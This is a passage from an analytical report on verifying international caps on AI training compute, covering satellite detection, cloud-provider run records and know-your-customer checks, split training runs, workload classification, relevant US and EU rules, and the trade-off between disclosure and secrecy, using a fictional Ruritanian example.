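| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on so small a building | 1 month |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 10 months |
| 100 H100s | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

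The times assume 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten rely partly on a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW and missed all four that used less. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 MW. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

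The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, and Ruritania's declared total could still be accurate for every chip on its list.

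Whistleblowers, building permits and sales records might reveal what satellites miss, but a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents. Tracking new chips from the factory would help more over time. If no new chip escaped tracking, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

### Why lower caps make totals weaker evidence

Most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP each, so the highest caps in the published drafts would not have stopped them. That compute figure includes post-training, according to a later clarification reported by backslashN. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A treaty meant to stop developers from training models like these would need a cap below 10^26 FLOP, and the cap would have to be lowered over time.

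How fast it would fall is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training compute:

capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. Data from three families of Meta's Llama models gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is rough, because the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the model family, and the calculation assumes the same rate of progress at every scale of training. Scher and Thiergart cite an earlier estimate of about three.

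Suppose a cap of 10^26 FLOP is right today and the factor of six holds. The table shows what a verifier would face in a state with a million known chips, assuming the same chip speed, utilisation and 90-day period as before.

| Years from now | Cap covering the same capability | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Accounting error that would hide one such run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 3.2% |
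| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 | 0.015% |

After a year, a 5% error in the national account could hide nine runs at the cap, and a single forbidden run would fit in a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably. After two years, the same error could hide more than fifty runs at the cap. Even if the computing needed fell only threefold a year, 1,200 chips would be enough for a forbidden run after three years. Better meters could offset some of this at known sites, but not at hidden ones.

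Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large share of computing from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster chips, and training methods that need less communication between machines, will let a forbidden run fit into smaller or more scattered facilities. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that whether they were depended on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. He estimated that even if recent improvements cut the requirement threefold, matching one of Anthropic's strongest models might still take 10^26 FLOP, which is barely enough for the checks described here to detect.

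The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed would avoid part of this problem. They would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would not have to fall each time algorithms improved, because the loss already reflects the improvement. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The limit would also need a different kind of inspection, since inspectors can't determine a model's loss by counting chips or reading power meters.

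## What do customer and run records add?

Companies that rent out chips already keep much of what a run record would contain, because they need it for billing and maintenance. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers. They concluded that governments could use these companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they use banks to fight money laundering.

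### What a cloud provider knows

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card number, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Network layout, traffic between servers, power use | Yes | Traffic and power, at a cost in performance |
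| Inside each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | In part, at a cost in performance |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings, the model | Normally not | Not applicable |

The core of a run record is the number of chips and the hours they ran, which a customer can hardly alter, though identity is much easier to fake. The provider's files don't include the estimated FLOP, so someone has to calculate it. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider can calculate an upper limit on it even without knowing what the customer ran, since no single job can have used more computing than the customer rented.

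*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes making customer identities more reliable by applying a banking requirement to compute providers. Know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who its customer is and who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Shell companies can hide that owner, but few customers rent enough chips for a large training run, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. The government could also make its own checks.

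Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that billing records can be used now and know-your-customer checks in the near term. A single provider could run these checks without new technology. Coordination among providers is harder, because a customer refused by one can go to another or divide its work among several.

### Three runs that build one model

Suppose Elphberg Labs, the Ruritanian company from the earlier example, has three subsidiaries in a larger neighbouring state, where the cap is 10^26 FLOP per training run. The first subsidiary rents 20,000 H100s from a cloud provider for 58 days, trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and saves it. The second continues training the model at another provider, and the third finishes it at yet another. Each stage is well below the cap, but together they form one linked run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20% over the cap.

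If the state's other companies also did a lot of training, a foreign verifier would see the following at each rung of the ladder:

| Rung | What the verifier sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National total | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | The total could come from many legal runs |
| 2. Totals per facility | About 2 × 10^26 FLOP at each of three sites | The same uncertainty at each site |
| 3. Runs without names | Three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, among others | Every run appears legal |
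| 4. Pseudonyms, different at each provider | Customers A-12, B-07 and C-31 | Every run still appears legal |
| 4. Pseudonyms, shared by all providers | Customer K-17 three times | One owner used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier asks what it built |
| 5. Named customers | Elphberg Labs three times | The same, and the verifier knows whom to ask |

The verifier can first detect the breach at the fourth rung, provided that all three providers use the same code for the same beneficial owner. Codes for the three subsidiaries would not help, even if the providers shared them. The verifier doesn't need the name Elphberg Labs to add up the three runs.

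A national register could issue the codes. Each provider would find out who owns its customer, send that information to the register and receive a code to enter in the run record. The foreign verifier would receive only the coded run records. Alternatively, providers could calculate the code themselves by hashing the owner's company registration number with a secret key. If they left out the key, anyone could hash every number in the public company register and look for a match. If Elphberg had rented chips in three countries, all three would have to use the same system.

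K-17's total does not prove that the three runs built one model instead of three smaller, legal ones. To link successive stages, the run record needs another entry, such as hashes of the model at the start and end of each run. If the model that left the first provider has the same hash as the one that arrived at the second, the two runs are linked. If the hashes differ, the runs could still be linked, because even a small change to the file changes its hash. The verifier would then have to ask the customer for evidence about what it trained.

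Shared codes work best when a company is deceiving its own government. If the government is helping the company, it can register the same owner under three different codes, and the verifier will see three unrelated customers. A treaty that relied on these codes would therefore need some way to check them against real names. The codes also wouldn't link the training stages of a model that changed hands between them, for example if one company trained it halfway and sold it to another. Only the entries for the starting and finished model could connect those records.

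### Adding up each owner's use

With shared codes, a verifier can use a simple test on each owner that rarely works for a whole state. If an owner's runs add up to less than the cap, none of them can have broken it, however they were linked. Suppose thirty owners carried out the hundred large runs in the earlier example, and only four of them each used more than the cap in total. The verifier could set aside the other twenty-six, except for the risk that a model changed hands.

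The sums could also give a warning before the breach. Ansari explains that Egan and Heim propose that providers track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and raise an alert at fixed fractions of a threshold. If the alert came at a quarter of the cap, the first provider would raise one 36 days after the start of the first run, and the second would do so after 94 days. By the second alert, the model would have used 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A body that received both alerts, with the same owner's code on each, could ask about the project before it reached the cap.

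Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as its total, since the customer might switch providers before reaching the threshold at any one of them. Elphberg's 20,000 chips do about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation, which would take them past the cap in 145 days. So the first provider could tell from the rate that a reportable run was possible, even though the customer left after 58 days.

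It is less clear how hard it would be to split a run across providers that don't share information. Heim and colleagues argue that a customer would need more than ten providers to evade a threshold, and that few companies can supply so much computing. But they assume a threshold just above today's largest models and a next generation that needs ten times as much computing. Elphberg's model is only 20% over the cap, so two providers would have been enough. A treaty cap meant to bind present models, or one that falls over time, would leave the verifier with many such cases.

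The stages could also run in parallel. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes such splits as hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. Scher and Thiergart advise a treaty's verifier to assume that a cloud provider's many customers may all be working for one actor.

### Choosing runs to inspect and assigning blame

Run records help inspectors choose which buildings to visit, which a national total can't do. Inspectors can start with runs just below the cap, owners whose runs add up to more than the cap, or entries that don't match the power readings. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They say a request to verify a suspicious run is like a selective tax audit.

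Records also help to establish who was responsible. If a verifier found Elphberg's finished model and knew only the national total, it could accuse the neighbouring state of a breach but could not show how the breach happened. With named records, it could compare what each party knew:

- If Elphberg gave the providers false ownership papers, the customer is responsible, and the state may have acted in good faith.
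- If a provider knew the owner and left it out of the record, the provider is responsible.
- If the records reached the ministry with the right owner and the ministry declared three unrelated customers, the state itself broke the treaty.

The remedies also depend on who broke the rules. A government can fine a customer or close its accounts, and it can revoke a provider's licence if it licenses providers. If the government itself makes a false declaration, it is up to the other parties to the treaty to respond. To apply the right remedy, someone must be able to match the code K-17 to a name, although that could be the state's own ministry, acting at the verifier's request. The records also expose commercial and strategic secrets, which is a reason to limit who can see the names.

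### Telling training from other work

A list of rented chips doesn't show which of them trained models. In workload classification, providers could ask customers to declare what they are using the chips for, then check the answers against measurements the providers already collect. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little external communication.

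The usual evidence that classification works comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on these data distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues, who cite the result, caution that researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use.

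A 5% error rate is also high when training is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are training runs, and its classifier mislabels 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. The classifier would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six of the provider's reports to the regulator would be false alarms. The provider could investigate further before reporting, which is why Heim and colleagues combine classification with customer declarations and follow-up checks.

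Above all, the 95% figure applies to users who weren't trying to hide anything. A customer who wants to avoid a cap has a reason to disguise training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classification that can withstand such disguises as an unsolved problem, and Ansari rates current methods as ready only where users cooperate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy overall but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. If the suspect owns the data centre, the method also requires hardware that prevents the owner from tampering with the readings.

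A provider can use classification to find customers who have misdescribed their work, but under a treaty between rival states, the foreign verifier must still establish that the provider, or the state behind it, reported the results honestly.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the categories

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. The cycle then repeats. Adjusting the model is training, but producing the answers is inference, the same operation as serving users. A developer can run the two steps on separate groups of chips, so the chips that produce answers may never be used to adjust the model.

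Reinforcement learning makes a training run harder to recognize. The run may use its chips unevenly, and it may send a lot of traffic out of the cluster if the model practises with outside tools, so it might lack two of the signs that Heim and colleagues expected of large training runs. They put reinforcement learning in a separate category called enhancement, which they described as refining a trained model with a smaller dataset. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments covered several kinds of training but not reinforcement learning.

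The size of the run also depends on which computing the treaty counts. Suppose three quarters of the computing in each of Elphberg's runs went to producing answers and one quarter to adjusting the model. If the treaty counts both, the model used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the cap. If it counts only the adjustments, the model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and is legal. A treaty should count both, since the developer produces the answers in order to train the model. A run record should list the two amounts separately so that a verifier can see how the state reached its figure.

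Even then, a developer might save its model's answers to ordinary users and train on them later. The same computing would first serve customers and then contribute to a new model, so nobody could classify it correctly at the time. The drafters would need a rule for such cases. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit for post-training than for other training, so it would also require states to decide which stage each piece of computing belongs to.

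One sign of training remains, because the developer has to change the model's internal numbers at some point. Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitors might detect those changes in a chip's memory, and estimate that the method could be ready in under three years. The method would show that training took place, but not how much of the inference elsewhere had contributed to it. They don't expect the precision of a chip's arithmetic to distinguish training from inference reliably.

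### What the records leave out

A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider and therefore no customer record. If Elphberg had run the third stage on its own cluster, the cloud records would show only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the cap. Ansari calls completeness the main weakness of billing data, for this reason and because each provider's records cover only its own machines.

The gap includes some of the most important developers. Heim and colleagues cite Google as a company that builds data centres for its own AI, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the companies that supplied their computing. Such a provider gains from the developer's success, so it has a reason to help conceal a run. Heim and colleagues propose that companies report internal use as if it came from a customer, and that governments support whistleblowers and carry out direct inspections.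 A treaty could require the same run record for every large cluster, whoever owns it, but in-house training would produce no bills from an independent business to confirm the entries.

Chip-hours also don't show how much the chips computed or what the computation was for. Elphberg's three runs took about 83 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation that is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but at 30% it is 9 × 10^25, which is under the cap. To prove the breach, a verifier with perfect records of the chips, hours and owner would still need evidence of utilisation and evidence that the chips were training a model rather than, for example, forecasting the weather.

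### What the law requires in December 2026

The United States came closest to requiring records of this kind. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, developers were to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second were to report the clusters' locations, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

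In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to put the duties of cloud providers into effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy, reproduces the text. Providers would have had to record every foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The rule would have exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all American, so the records could not have provided a complete list of training runs in the country.

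A separate section, 7.308, covered large training runs. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), a provider would have had 15 calendar days to report a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The duty would have applied even if the provider was only aware of a high probability of such training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal let the Secretary of Commerce decide how large a model had to be.

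If the neighbouring state in the example had such a rule, all three providers would have had to identify Elphberg Labs as the owner. If the model met the technical definition and the providers knew what their customer was doing, they would also have reported the runs to the same ministry, which could then have added them up.

The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's entry, based on a March 2025 copy of the text, lists it as proposed and not enacted. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), the identity checks also rested on an older order, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. But the instruction to require reports on AI training came from the order that the government later revoked.

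A new American rule now requires some ownership checks for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and restricts the supply of computing power from advanced chips to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

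Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, which applies to the combined computing of data centres that work together as one system. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far smaller than Elphberg. Data centres must look past subsidiaries to the parent company and add up computing across linked sites, which are two of the steps needed to detect a split run. But the rule licenses access to chips and doesn't create a register of training runs or link the use of unconnected providers.

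The European Union's threshold applies to developers, including those that train on their own chips. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The threshold was still 10^25 in April 2026, when Ansari reviewed it. He found that the EU relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures.

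## What does disclosure expose, and to whom?

Run records help a verifier catch a breach, but competitors and foreign governments could also use them to learn who trains models in a country, when, and on what scale. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. Evidence that a state is complying with a treaty can also help a rival outdo or attack it.

### Why states refuse inspections they would pass

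Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors would also learn about other things, such as how well a base is defended. This deters states even though limits would save both sides money and inspections could address each side's fear that the other will cheat.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal is possible only if the chance of catching a cheat, τ, lies between two limits:

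lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ τ ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

Above the upper limit, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, no amount of inspection makes a deal possible.

The lower limit depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving aside the discount for delay, a state gains nothing by arming in secret if:

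(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, G is the value of success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, which a cheat loses once the other side finds out. If S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, in arbitrary units, the monitor needs a 22% chance of catching the attempt when λ is 10%, and about 63% when λ is 20%. A battleship took years to build, while a training run takes months, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing it needs. A treaty on AI training would therefore probably face a high λ, and need a high chance of detection and a lot of disclosure to achieve it.

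Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

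In Iraq, the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but Saddam still obstructed inspectors' visits to the office and to his palaces, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. A state that refuses to name its data centres' customers might likewise be protecting an intelligence agency rather than an illegal training run, and its rivals could not easily tell which.

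Fears about what disclosure exposes can be exaggerated. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and they accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles whose inspections did not expose unrelated secrets. Leadership changes or domestic unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

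*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) applies the trade-off to AI. It argues that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the verifier learns beyond what the treaty requires, and how much the rival could have found out alone. If an inspection would reveal only what a rival's spies already know, the inspected state loses nothing by allowing it.

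By that last test, a state gives away less by declaring its chips than by declaring its training. Outsiders can already follow chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of these shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips were more powerful. Training is harder to see. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic contacted the academic Ethan Mollick in early 2025, after he had published an article, and told him that its model Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

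### What each rung reveals

Totals per facility show which sites matter most. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target data centres. Baker and colleagues accept that an enemy could choose targets from a list of sites, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object more than businesses. They think special hardware could let inspectors monitor military chips without learning the chips' exact locations, and they advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment.

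Run records also reveal a company's training schedule. Ruritania's entry for Strelsau ends on 18 April, so a competitor could guess when the new model will go on sale. The entry also lists 5.6 million chip-hours and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, from which anyone can calculate that utilisation was 40%. A company may want to hide that figure because it shows how efficient its software is. If the provider assumed 40% when it estimated the FLOP, however, the calculation reveals nothing about efficiency. Several runs of increasing size over a year might also show that a company was testing a method before a much larger run.

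A pseudonym protects a customer only until someone links it to that customer once. Suppose Elphberg Labs announces a model three weeks after a run by the customer listed as K-17 ends, and no other customer's dates fit. Readers of the register now know that K-17 is Elphberg and can pick out all its other runs, past and future. Ruritania could issue new codes every year, but then a verifier could no longer add up the compute used in a run that continued from December into January.

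Named records would also expose military and intelligence customers. Ruritania could leave their runs out, but compute accounting would then show chip-hours not matched to any declared use. Ruritania could instead list the runs as "government", which would hide the agency but still reveal the amount of computing.

Named records may also contain personal data. The American rule proposed in 2024 would have covered email addresses and telephone numbers. A verifier doesn't need either to identify the owner of a large run, so the provider could keep them in its own files.

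### Are records of use more sensitive than lists of chips?

The declarations of use that Baker and colleagues have in mind would include training code, data and model weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model). These are an AI company's main assets, and anyone who obtained them could use them directly. A list of data centres would be less useful to a competitor.

That reason doesn't apply to the run records on Ruritania's ladder, which contain only times, places, chips, chip-hours and estimated FLOP. Nobody could rebuild a model from them. If each entry takes up 200 bytes, all seven runs fit into 1.4 kilobytes, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that a compliance test with a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm, but a record with fixed fields has no field that could hold one. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*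 (2024), one advantage of compute limits is that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify compute use without disclosing proprietary details.

Without the models and code, the ranking depends on who obtains the information. A competitor would still learn more from run records, since a list of chips doesn't show what a company is working on. A military planner might prefer the list, because it gives the chips' locations. So the claim still holds for commercial secrets, though by a much smaller margin, and may be wrong for military ones.

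Checking a record can expose far more information than the record contains. For inspectors to rerun part of a job, someone must have kept the training data or the users' prompts, which might include medical files or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such data for perhaps a few days, or letting the data's owners keep it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes much more intrusive checks, for an agreement that would restrict research itself. Developers would submit their training runs, including all the code, to inspectors, who would look for new methods that the agreement restricts. Classifiers would also scan users' prompts and models' answers. A treaty that limits only the amount of computing would not require declarations this detailed.

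### What a total gives away

Even a national compute total, the least detailed declaration, can reveal information about individual developers. Coe and Vaynman mention that voluntary reports may allow unintended inferences. In a country with two large developers, for example, either one could subtract its own compute from the total to estimate the other's.

Suppose Ruritania publishes a total of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Elphberg Labs used 2.9 × 10^25, its competitor Rassendyll Systems 1.7 × 10^25 and a university 0.2 × 10^25. Rassendyll subtracts its own use from the total and estimates Elphberg's at 3.1 × 10^25, which is only 7% too high. Elphberg does the same and overestimates Rassendyll's use by 12%. Without the university, both estimates would be exact.

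Quarterly totals would give away the schedule too. In units of 10^25 FLOP, Rassendyll might see this:

| Quarter | National total | Rassendyll's own use | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| April to June | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| July to September | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| October to December | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Rassendyll could conclude that Elphberg trained heavily in the spring, did little or nothing in the summer and started a new project in the autumn.

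Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish the combined sales of an industry with few firms, and they use rules to decide which totals to withhold. Under a dominance rule, an office withholds a total if the n largest contributors make up more than k% of it. With n = 2 and k = 85, it would withhold Ruritania's total, because Elphberg and Rassendyll account for 96% of it.

The p-percent rule tests the subtraction directly. Let T be the total, and x₁ and x₂ the largest and second-largest contributions. The second-largest contributor can estimate the largest as T − x₂, and the estimate is too high by whatever everyone else contributed. The office withholds the total if that error is less than p% of the true figure:

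T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

For Ruritania, the left side is 0.2 × 10^25. If p is 15, the right side is about 0.44 × 10^25, so the office would withhold the total under this rule as well.

A state that withholds one figure often has to withhold a second to protect the first. If Ruritania left out Zenda's total but published the national total and those for Strelsau and Hentzau, anyone could work out that Zenda used 1.5 × 10^25.

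A state that withholds its total, as a statistical office can, hasn't shown that it obeyed a national cap. Ruritania could instead publish only that it stayed below the cap of 6 × 10^25, and give the exact total to inspectors, who need it for compute accounting. Rassendyll could then subtract its own figure from the cap, but would learn only that Elphberg used less than 4.3 × 10^25. A foreign government can't do the subtraction without one company's figure, but if it steals Rassendyll's records, it also learns roughly how much compute Elphberg used.

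### Who receives the records

The risk from any of these records depends on who receives them, and so does their value as evidence.

| Recipient | Risk to secrets | Value to the rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Home regulator only | Lowest abroad; companies still depend on their own government's discretion | Little, unless the rival trusts the regulator |
| Neutral inspectorate | Low, if nobody infiltrates it | As much as the rival trusts the inspectors |
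| Rival state | Highest; it sees everything in the record | Highest; it can compare the record with its own intelligence |

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification from indirect verification, in which a domestic agency acts as an intermediary between the foreign verifier and the companies. They expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, and provers to prefer indirect verification because it lets them protect their most valuable secrets. States could make a domestic regulator more credible by sending experts to assess each other's systems, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do with anti-money-laundering rules. Such a review could show that Ruritania's regulator was competent, but not that it told the truth about the Strelsau run.

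Disclosure carries risks for companies too, even if all records stay in the country. A regulator with a record of every large training run would know each developer's plans, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralize information and power.

In principle, a neutral inspectorate removes the trade-off, because it can examine everything and report only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman explain that states still hesitate because they may suspect the inspectors of bias or fear that the rival will infiltrate the inspectorate. The CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

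Harack and colleagues propose checking models and code in a data centre that both sides build and inspect, preferably in a neutral country. Neither side could see the other's data there. They acknowledge that the data centre would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. An inspectorate that only added up run records could use just a few well-guarded computers, but those records are so small that one spy could copy all of them.

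Direct disclosure to a rival has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's nuclear compliance themselves. It would suit two states that trust no third party, and it would work better where the rival already knows a lot. A country whose companies and newspapers publish most of what the records contain reveals less new information than a secretive one, so the same level of disclosure can expose one treaty partner much more than the other.

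### What providers can lawfully hand over

A government can declare customer records only if it can obtain them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines how far the US Constitution allows the government to obtain such records.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it doesn't generally protect information that people voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person had dialled. Lu expects courts to extend it to usage logs and the amount of computing a customer bought.

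Encrypted data and models would probably keep their protection, because the customer has taken steps to hide them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer services in which the provider can't read the customer's work. But the law is unsettled. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy, and courts disagree about whether customers give up their rights when they accept a provider's terms of service.

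Whether the Fourth Amendment applies to a provider's search also depends on what the government requires the provider to do. Several appeals courts have held that companies that choose to scan for child abuse images are not government agents, even though the law requires them to report what they find. If a law forced cloud providers to search customers' data for signs of training, a court could well decide that they were acting as government agents, and the search would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

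Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu thinks courts would probably uphold a duty to report runs above a compute threshold, since such reports are factual and providers already collect the information. A duty to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, as in the American rule proposed in 2024, would be more doubtful. A general order to build a way around customers' encryption would probably fail.

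By this reasoning, an American regulator could collect nearly everything on Ruritania's ladder, including the names. But a provider that can't see inside an encrypted job may not know that the job trained a model, even if it can report the 5.6 million chip-hours used. The law could require the customer to declare the training instead. Lu deals with disclosure to the American government, and a treaty would need further rules on whether that government could pass named records to foreigners.

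### Detail only for runs near the cap

States could answer many of these objections by disclosing details only for the largest training runs. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, for example, a state might submit full records for runs above half the cap and only the total compute and number of runs for the rest. It would not have to name a university that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification and move to more intrusive checks only if necessary.

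A company could avoid the threshold by splitting a run. Elphberg's three runs in the neighbouring state used 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, so none would need a full record, although together they broke the cap. Harack and colleagues suggest testing a sample of smaller jobs, which works well against a run split into many pieces. If a company divides a run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors pick 1% of all jobs at random, the chance that they miss every piece is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the run is split into three pieces, the inspectors have only a 3% chance of picking at least one.

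The threshold would have to apply to each owner's combined use to catch Elphberg. Someone, most likely the home regulator, would then need linked records of the smaller runs too, even if no foreigner saw them.

The threshold would also have to fall with the cap. If the cap fell sixfold a year, a threshold of half the cap would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, and the university would have to submit a full record too.

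The runs closest to the cap are probably the ones that companies and governments most want to hide, because they tend to produce the strongest models. Asking for detail only on those runs would keep most customers' records private but would still expose the developers with the most to lose. Protecting those developers would require limits on who sees the records, or cryptography that lets a state prove facts about the records without revealing them.

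## How did earlier treaties combine totals with itemised records?

Governments faced a similar choice when they limited warheads, nuclear material and chemicals. In each case they shared totals more widely than itemised records. Negotiators tried to build a comparable system for biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001, partly over concerns about protecting secrets.

| Treaty | Totals | Itemised records | Who sees the records | Main checks |
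|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2011–2026) | Warheads, launchers, missiles and bombers | Each missile, launcher and bomber | The other state | Satellites, notifications, up to 18 inspections a year |
| Nuclear safeguards | Stock of material in each part of a plant | Batches of material | International Atomic Energy Agency | Measurements, seals, cameras, inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | National output and trade for listed chemicals | Individual plants | The inspectorate and, under confidentiality rules, other members | Comparison of trade figures, inspections |
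| Biological Weapons Convention | None required | None required | Members exchange voluntary reports | No inspectorate |

### Warheads under New START

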